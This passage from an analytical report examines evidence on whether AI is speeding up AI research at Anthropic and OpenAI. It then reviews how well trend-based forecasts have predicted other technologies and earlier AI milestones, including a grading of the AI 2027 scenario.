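METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen to about 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

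METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The spread of reasoning models is an obvious candidate. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, while a fourth showed no acceleration. If a developer adopted reasoning models halfway through METR's baseline period, the baseline would mix slow and fast progress, and continuing at the fast rate would look like an acceleration of 1.3x to 1.5x. This could explain a substantial part of METR's result without AI speeding up its own development. But it fits less well with a change of pace in October 2025, when reasoning models had already been available for about a year.

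According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this, because a developer can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

Part of the disagreement may be about how to classify spending on AI agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures the growth of research effort by averaging the logarithmic growth rates of all inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. For example, if staff take a third of the budget and double each year, while experiments take the other two thirds and triple, research effort grows 2.6x a year.

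Now suppose agents take a tenth of the budget, with staff and experiments sharing the rest in the same proportion. If the use of agents grows elevenfold in five months, as it did at OpenAI between May and October, research effort grows at a rate of 4.2x a year while the surge lasts. Analysts could correctly call this either an increase in spending or a contribution by AI. METR and the two economists conflict only if the extra money went mainly to people and experiments. The paper found no published data on what share of their research budgets developers spend on running agents, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for a real company.

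METR had far better data than outsiders, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the findings harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

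METR's conclusions depended on redacted material, but METR was free to publish them and to say so. It also takes no payment from the companies it studies. Its estimate therefore deserves more weight than a claim by Anthropic alone, but less than an estimate that others could reproduce. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's staff disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the evidence.

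### What OpenAI's agents complete alone

OpenAI published more of its data on 18 November. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate doubled to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers gave the agents these tasks during their work, so the tasks include the vague instructions and faulty tools that benchmark designers try to remove.

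Success varied greatly by type of work. The table combines two overlapping breakdowns, and some of its figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
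| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The rows where agents are weakest matter most for the pace of research, because people still have to do the work that agents can't. If agents did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only twice as fast.

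OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These accounts are subjective, but they are more informative than a general estimate of productivity because they concern particular ideas. They suggest that agents had only begun to contribute to developing core ideas, the part of research that is hardest to automate.

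OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rates exaggerate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to choose tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they gave better agents harder problems of the same length.

### Naam's critique: the level and the growth rate

Naam claims that AI can reliably do only very short tasks in real research. At an 80% success rate, he puts the limit at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which gives the 41-fold and 33-fold gaps with benchmark-based horizons mentioned earlier. He also claims that the gap is widening, because the horizon at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

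Naam adjusted the 16-minute figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Such problems have a large effect at high success rates. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent with a measured success rate of 72% would have completed 80% of the possible tasks. No agent could score above 80% if one task in five were impossible.

METR's curve relating success to task length can be fitted to OpenAI's two published figures for each month, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale:

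| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The second row is only a rough guide, because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks used to fit it. On the October curve, agents complete 72% of tasks that take 32 minutes. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible, that would be 80% of the possible ones, so the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes instead of 16. Doubling Naam's figure in the same way would still leave a gap of about sixteenfold at OpenAI, so his claim about the level would hold even if this adjustment were considerably off. The larger correction, for experts' familiarity with their own code, may be up to tenfold, as the previous section explained.

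METR's own work also supports his point about the level. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. An agent whose solutions pass such tests 80% of the time might therefore produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time.

The claim about growth is less secure. At 50% success, the horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Over seven months, that is growth of 2.6x compared with 3.8x, so the gap widened, but only by about half. Growth was very slow only at the 80% level, where impossible tasks and faulty tools matter most. If such problems cause a fixed share of failures, better models can't remove them, and the 80% horizon will rise slowly however fast the models improve. Naam's four-month period is also short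 for measuring a trend.

This is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. An agent that reliably completes only 16-minute tasks can still save a researcher hours each day if the researcher checks its work and gives it the next task. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Staff surveys

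People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial (METR, 2026), developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gain may have been much larger, because the trial was missing some of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most.

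Surveys give higher figures. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew how unreliable such answers had been. The Decoder reported a median estimate of 4x among 130 Anthropic employees in March. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model gave an average estimate of about 12x in informal Slack polls, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

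METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. METR had also criticised an employee survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, broad questions and framing (METR, 2026).

OpenAI asked a better question, one that made respondents consider a trade-off, though a hypothetical one. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that 60% of the team with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). Someone who believed in a 12x gain should be willing to give up 92% of the team. *My picture of the present in AI*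 gives a similar estimate, that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

Counting code avoids relying on developers' estimates of their own productivity, but converting the count into a productivity gain requires assumptions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In one standard formula, output is multiplied by 8^s, where s is coding's share of research. A share of one third gives 2x, but a share of one fifth gives only 1.5x. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain, which would be lower still if AI writes longer or less useful code.

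### The automation index and the expenditure horizon

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a new model could change the index by rating the same work differently.

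The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research gets done. If Claude completed its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude also helps people with the remaining 74%, the gain could be much larger, but the index would not show it.

Extrapolating from the index's two readings is also risky. A straight line through them, taking the first as 1%, reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve of the kind often used for the spread of new technology reaches it in October 2026. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly all of it will be automated by the end of that year. The index is useful for seeing whether delegation is increasing, but two readings are too few to predict a precise date.

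An expenditure horizon would compare agents and people more objectively. It is the budget up to which an agent produces better results than people who cost the same. Suppose an agent scores 50 points on a research problem for $100 and gains 5 points each time its budget doubles. People score 20 points for $100 but gain 10 with each doubling. They catch up after six doublings, so the horizon is $6,400. If a new model scored 10 points more at every budget, the horizon would rise to $25,600.

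In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed ways to compare agents with people at different levels of spending. Such measures are becoming more important as developers run many agents at once. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) put the figure for the heaviest users above $7,000. By October, the median had risen to $2,400 and the heaviest users had reached $23,000. These amounts show how much agents do, but not whether the same money would have bought better research from people.

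An expenditure horizon could answer that question, and outsiders could measure it for any released model. But it requires paying skilled people to work on the same problems, which would be very expensive for long projects. It would track AI's effect on research more reliably than a model's ratings of its own work, and both are better than asking staff how productive they feel.

### What would settle the dispute?

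Outsiders can follow some public research. METR has looked for signs that discovery is speeding up in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and has separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check such records, but these records omit the experiments on large models that companies keep secret.

Companies already have most of the missing data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, the share of research spending that goes to each input, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. The spending data would help most to settle the disagreement between METR and the two economists. OpenAI says the law should require AI developers to report such indicators.

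Even without those data, the next year should help distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its progress should slow towards the industry's pace once it has caught up. If the switch to reasoning models caused most of the change, progress should settle at its new pace. If AI's contribution is growing, progress should keep accelerating even if staff and computing power grow no faster than before. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

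## How well have indicators forecast other technologies?

AI indicators have short histories, but the same methods can be tested on decades of data from other technologies. In those data, past costs have been useful for predicting later costs, although the typical error often reaches a factor of two within a decade. Trends have been much less reliable for predicting when a new technology would appear or how widely people would use it, and some trends have stopped abruptly while closely related ones continued.

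### When one technology leads another

A precursor trend is a trend in one technology that a second technology later follows. In 1962 Ralph Lenz, an engineer with the US Air Force, used the speed of combat aircraft to forecast the speed of transport aircraft. Transport speeds plausibly followed combat speeds because governments paid for faster engines and airframes, which manufacturers adapted for airlines once they were cheap and reliable enough.

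In *A New Phase in Aviation?*, Cockburn observed that military and civil speeds had both doubled every decade for over 50 years. At that rate, airliners half as fast as fighters would be ten years behind them. The actual lags were roughly that long. For example, the P-80, a US jet fighter of 1945, flew at a little under 600 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 airliner matched it 13 years later.

The first fighter capable of Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, entered service in 1958. Adding another 13 years gives a forecast of 1971 for a Mach 2 airliner. Concorde reached Mach 2 in a test flight in 1970 but didn't carry paying passengers until 1976. Airlines put 14 Concordes into service and retired the last in 2003, and today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the 707.

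The precursor had correctly indicated what engineers could build, but it didn't show whether airlines would buy it. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. It was also very loud, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom. The ban ruled out many of the most profitable routes. Combat aircraft stopped getting much faster at around the same time. While the trend still held, Cockburn had warned that the factors behind it had changed and that prediction needed a new basis. Operating cost per seat would have been a useful second indicator.

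The management scholar James Bright proposed a more general method in *Evaluating Signals of Technological Change*, which the *Harvard Business Review* published in 1970. Ozaki, Del Rey and de Almeida (2011) describe him as one of the first to discuss why companies should monitor their surroundings for technological change. Bright's method has four steps:

1. Search for events that may be early signs of an important change.
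2. Work out the consequences if the signs are genuine and the trend continues.
3. Choose the measurements, policies and decisions to follow in order to check the speed and direction of the change.
4. Report the results to managers in time for them to act.

The third step guards against the mistake in the aircraft forecast because it includes policies and customers' decisions as well as technical performance. But the method has no known error rate, since its results depend on which signs a company notices and how it interprets them.

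### Wright's law and Moore's law

Statistical tests need a rule precise enough to produce a number. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed one for aircraft: the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In symbols,

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where w measures how quickly costs fall as producers gain experience. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so a 20% fall per doubling means that w is about 0.32.

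Suppose a factory has made 1,000 batteries, the latest one cost $100 to make, and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. After three doublings, at 8,000 batteries, the cost is 100 × 0.8³, or about $51. Reaching $25 takes about 6.2 doublings, or about 74,000 batteries. Wright's law doesn't predict when this will happen, because that depends on how fast the factory makes batteries.

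Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. In its general form, it states that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = starting cost × e^(−rate × years)

The two laws give the same forecast if cumulative production grows steadily. If the number of batteries ever made grows 30% a year, Wright's law implies that their cost falls by about 8% a year. If that growth then slows to 10% a year, Wright's law implies a fall of 3% a year and a cost of $74 after ten years. Extending the old yearly trend would give a forecast of $43.

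### What the tests found

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a law only to data from before some past year and comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A third law, which relates cost to each year's production instead of cumulative production, did worse at short horizons. A fourth, which combined Wright's and Moore's laws, was dropped because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the choice of law mattered far less than the technology being forecast.

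Wright's and Moore's laws performed similarly because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right. The data also include few technologies whose production fell sharply, the case in which the laws would differ most.

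Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how errors grow with the forecast horizon. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock whose effect lasts. If an analyst estimates the trend from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, then

average squared error in log cost ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second grows because the estimated trend is slightly wrong, which takes the forecast further off course every year. A longer history reduces only the second term.

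Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because unusually good or bad years tended to come in runs. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

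Technologies whose costs fell faster also progressed more erratically. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. The table applies these results, including the doubling of squared errors, to a five-year forecast based on 16 years of data.

| | Slowly improving technology | Rapidly improving technology |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost | 10% | 39% |
| Forecast improvement over five years | 1.6x | 12x |
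| Typical error in cost | 1.4x | 4.3x |
| Equivalent error in timing | 3.5 years | 2.9 years |

The cost of a rapidly improving technology is much harder to forecast than that of a slowly improving one, but the error in timing is about the same for both. Even when a trend doesn't break, a forecast that a technology will reach some cost in five years can easily be three years early or late. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, fell by a factor of about 2.3 each year. AI training compute has grown about 5x a year, so applying the formula for forecast error to it means extrapolating well beyond the evidence.

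### Solar power against official projections

In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 to 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew about 40% a year.

The IEA has long replied to such criticism that its scenarios describe what would happen under stated policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of its capacity figures, since governments introduced subsidies the agency had not assumed. It is less convincing for costs, which had been falling for decades. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs fell 15% a year. Compounded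 over the decade, the average projection would have left costs at nearly four times their actual level.

Extending the long-run trend would have given a better forecast. The price of solar modules, the panels themselves, had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond extended that trend from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to forecast about 15 cents in 2030. They gave only about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents per watt, already below the central forecast for 2030. That price was still within the 95% range for 2024, though near the bottom, because their formula gives such wide ranges.

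In an earlier forecast, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to predict the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of five. The 2030 range, 0.4 to 11 cents, runs from almost free to more expensive than coal power at the time. A planner could use it to judge whether solar deserved investment, but it was too wide for setting a budget.

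In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with earlier expert estimates and with what models based on Wright's or Moore's law would have predicted from data available at the time. The models' central estimates were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*. The models' ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost, partly because experts generally gave narrower ranges.

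All the methods, including the models, underestimated progress in almost every technology. The researchers suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The six results are therefore not independent. One of the researchers warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered one period and a group of related technologies.

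Experts have been too pessimistic about the cost of solar power but too optimistic about the cost of nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, US forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were about three times too low. Experts would have forecast both technologies better if they had given more weight to existing trends. Many published projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025).

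Solar power spread more slowly than its falling cost might suggest. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* attributes this to climate politics and opposition from established energy companies. It also reports that module prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, their main raw material, became much more expensive. Gambhir (2021) lists raw material shortages and physical limits on performance among the reasons a cost trend may not last.

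### Clock speed: a trend that stopped

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it can take each second. Intel's first Pentium, in 1993, ran at 60 megahertz, and its fastest Pentium 4, in late 2004, ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Clock speed doubled about every two years over that period. Another decade at that pace would have brought it to roughly 120 gigahertz, but in 2014 the fastest desktop processors ran at between 4 and 5 gigahertz.

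The limit was heat. For a given chip design,

power ≈ constant × voltage² × clock speed

As engineers made transistors smaller, they also lowered the voltage, which let them raise the clock speed without producing much more heat per unit of area. By about 2004, lowering the voltage further made transistors leak too much current even when switched off. Engineers stopped lowering it, and a faster clock then produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove.

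Engineers could still make transistors smaller, so transistor counts kept rising, and engineers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for 2014 to 2018 fell within the forecast ranges.

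Clock speed and transistor counts had risen together for decades, so their history alone gave little reason to expect one to stop without the other. Someone who used clock speed to measure total computing power would have concluded after 2004 that progress had ended, while transistor counts didn't show the slowdown for programs that could use only one core.

Heat density, the factor that limited clock speed, gave some warning. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, pointed out that if existing trends continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor within a few years. That was impossible in a desktop computer, so some trend had to change. Heat density didn't show which one, but it gave analysts a reason to stop extrapolating clock speed about three years before it levelled off.

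### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

The hindcasts above show what a method would have predicted. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) instead graded published forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

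Experts nevertheless made the most forecasts that eventually came true. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This difference may partly reflect the questions each method was used to answer, since forecasters usually extrapolate when they have a measurable trend and ask experts when they don't. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have done better on the experts' questions.

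The forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, so always adding or subtracting a few years would not improve a typical date. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and the data could not explain why. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar pattern in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half of the predictions proved good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication did. A plausible reason is that electronic components improved steadily, which made many products feasible at a roughly predictable pace.

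*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) judges *MIT Technology Review*'s record of selecting breakthroughs to be poor and suggests that the magazine's editors put too much weight on new science. It argues that monitoring improvements in components such as processors and lasers might work better, because these improvements eventually make new products economically feasible.

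Grading such forecasts requires judgement. For the forecast "by 2000, schools will make wide use of computers", one grader might require a computer in every school, while another might require one on every desk. Fye and colleagues had to interpret some forecasts, especially those from government documents, before they could measure them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gave up on drawing strong lessons from past long-range exercises because many forecasts were too vague, the information needed to check others was hard to find, and forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were.

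*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that when experts state ranges, the actual values fall outside them too often. A proper test would apply different methods to the same questions in advance, but Muehlhauser points out that researchers would have to wait at least ten years for the results. Published accuracy rates are therefore best for comparing broad classes of method, and are too uncertain to give the probability that a particular forecast will come true.

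### Systems built to keep forecasting

Two US defence agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how to build a system that could continuously forecast disruptive technologies, meaning those with sudden and unexpected effects. The council's report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), warned that relying only on historical data leads forecasters to expect gradual change. It recommended combining trends with scenarios and contributions from experts and the public.

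The proposed system would follow several possible futures instead of predicting the most likely one. Its operators would

- identify the events that might precede each disruption
- choose measurements and set thresholds for them
- update the forecasts as data arrived
- help decision-makers adjust their plans as probabilities changed
- keep old forecasts so that others could audit them.

The council's second report, also from 2010, distinguishes signposts from signals. A signal is any relevant piece of data, such as a large order by Apple for a new type of touch screen. A signpost must be important enough to require a decision, and reasonable people must be able to agree on whether it has happened.

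There is little evidence about how well the design works. The council examined three existing systems, TechCast, Delta Scan and X2. X2, which the US defence sponsor had commissioned in 2007, had not produced enough data for a meaningful analysis. The council argued that technology forecasting is valuable because it reduces surprise, not because it predicts accurately. Reducing surprise is a reasonable aim, but nobody can tell whether a system has achieved it without a record of missed events and false alarms.

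Automated searches are especially prone to false alarms. The council calculated that checking a million data items for correlations between pairs could take a trillion computations, but chance correlations are now a bigger obstacle than computing power. A million items form about 500 billion distinct pairs. If even one in a million unrelated pairs appeared strongly correlated by chance, the search would return about 500,000 meaningless patterns.

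In the 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a program called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). Its teams wrote software to scan scientific papers and patents, identify emerging technical fields and give evidence for each choice. The idea was that researchers' language, citations and collaborations would change before products reached the market.

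A team at Columbia University tried to predict which technical terms would become prominent in later research (McKeown, Daumé and colleagues, *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, 2016). Their program used 3.8 million full articles and 48 million records that gave only details such as authors and citations. The full articles were more useful than the records, even though there were far fewer of them, and combining the two worked best.

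The test shows that papers contain early evidence of what other researchers will study, but not that the same signals predict useful technology. In 1989, two chemists' claim to have achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature led to a rush of papers, but other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. A program that measured only scientific attention would have counted the claim as a success.

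### Technologies missing from the data

Studies of technological progress mostly cover technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and production, so a product that companies abandoned after four years could not qualify. Suppose 100 technologies become cheaper for several years, and then half stall and disappear. In a database of the survivors, early trends would appear to continue nearly always, although only 50% of them did.

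Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they had not become significantly cheaper. These included crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. They based this choice on each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They report that removing various other data hardly changed their results, and their measured errors include those from trends that changed direction. But such checks cannot account for technologies that never entered the database, so the published error rates are probably too low for a young technology whose survival is uncertain.

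New technologies also have too little history for a reliable trend. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) studied electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Forecasts differed substantially depending on whether one type of electrolyser benefits from experience with another, even when each doubling of production cut costs by the same percentage. Forecasters can instead ask experts how complex a design is, rather than what it will cost, and then use the cost trends of similarly complex technologies. In a test described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), ranges produced this way overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs of wind and solar technologies. These figures are encouraging, but a wide enough range would overlap with almost any outcome.

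A good forecast requires a long record, enough investment to keep production growing, and a unit that stays the same, such as a watt of solar capacity. Many cost trends have met these conditions. Adoption is less predictable because it also depends on rules, infrastructure and what people want. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) notes that these factors differ between countries. Breakthroughs are even harder to forecast because a technology that doesn't exist yet has no cost history to extend.

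## How accurate have indicator-based AI forecasts been?

Forecasters who extrapolated indicators have nearly always been right that AI would improve, but they have often overestimated or underestimated the pace by a factor of two or more. Few of the dates they predicted for major milestones have arrived. In the best-known case, the scenario *AI 2027*, the forecasters graded their own accuracy.

### Five forecasts and their baselines

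A forecast is easiest to grade if it names a quantity and a date. Comparing it with a baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "last year's growth will continue", shows whether it was more accurate than a simple guess.

| Made | Indicator | Forecast | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Compute of the largest training run | Doubles every 3.4 months, if the trend continues | Doubled about every 8 months to July 2025 | Every 24 months (Moore's law) |
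| August 2021 | Best score on MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | 7% (no change) |
| March 2025 | Time horizon, February 2026 | 3.3 hours, if the trend continues | About 12 hours | 1 hour (no change) |
| April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 72% (no change) |
| April 2025 | Leading developer's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | About $17bn (tripling, as in 2024) |

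OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), the source of the first row, found that the compute of the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, in late 2017. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for a while but did not promise that it would. At the measured rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would have grown from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to about 2.7 × 10^31 by July 2025. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, or roughly 55,000 times less. Moore's law would have come closer, with a figure about 200 times too low. AlphaGo Zero was a bad starting point because its training run was unusually large. GPT-3, two and a half years later, used only about twice as much compute.

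In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. Their forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was too cautious. They expected the best model to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that was surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva passed 50% in June 2022. The forecasters also underestimated scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (57% forecast, 67.5% reached), but slightly overestimated how well models would recognise images altered to fool them (70% forecast, 67% reached).

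AI progress in mathematics also surprised another group of forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. A single event can't prove either probability wrong, but this one favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of nearly 4.

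METR's main estimate in March 2025 was that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a time horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied 3.3 hours a year later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a low end of 5. METR had also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, with time horizons doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, this faster rate rested on only six data points and seemed speculative. A four-month doubling time would have implied 8 hours, much closer to the 12-hour estimate.

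The recent trend predicted time horizons better than the older trend did, but it predicted training compute far worse. A forecaster could not have told beforehand from the two data sets which acceleration would last. The 2026 post expected the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027 because developers would not be able to keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's November reading of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, though the forecast covers another year.

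Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research overestimated and then underestimated AI progress within a year. Before 2025, he found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR initially measured its horizon at 2.3 hours. Greenblatt then projected that horizons would double every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of about 3.5 hours, that rate gives roughly 9 hours by late March 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

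The last two rows of the table are from *AI 2027*. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was further off than a forecast of no change would have been. Its revenue forecast was good, but so was the baseline, so we can't learn much from it about the forecasters' skill.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming in early 2027 and surpass people at everything by the end of that year. Its many numerical predictions make it unusually easy to check. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on the quantities it predicted had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

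A pace of 65% means that events take 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5 times, as long as in the scenario. For example, the scenario's leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI got there in October, after six, which is a third of the predicted pace. An analyst can turn a pace into a date:

projected date = April 2025 + months into the scenario ÷ pace

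An event that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months in, would happen in December 2027 at 65% of the scenario's pace, in August 2027 at 75%, and in March 2027 at 90%. This assumes that one ratio applies to the whole scenario, which is doubtful when the scenario has AI speeding up its own development, because a delay in the early steps also delays the acceleration they are supposed to cause.

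The table gives the February verdicts and a rough check against what the scenario implied for the end of 2026, where figures reported earlier allow one.

| Item | February 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | Slightly ahead | Ahead: Anthropic at over $65bn a year, against $55bn |
| Leading company's valuation | Behind | Slightly behind: a little over $2tn, against $2.5tn |
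| Time horizon at 80% success | On pace, or at 66% of it | Well behind: about 9 hours, against three working weeks |
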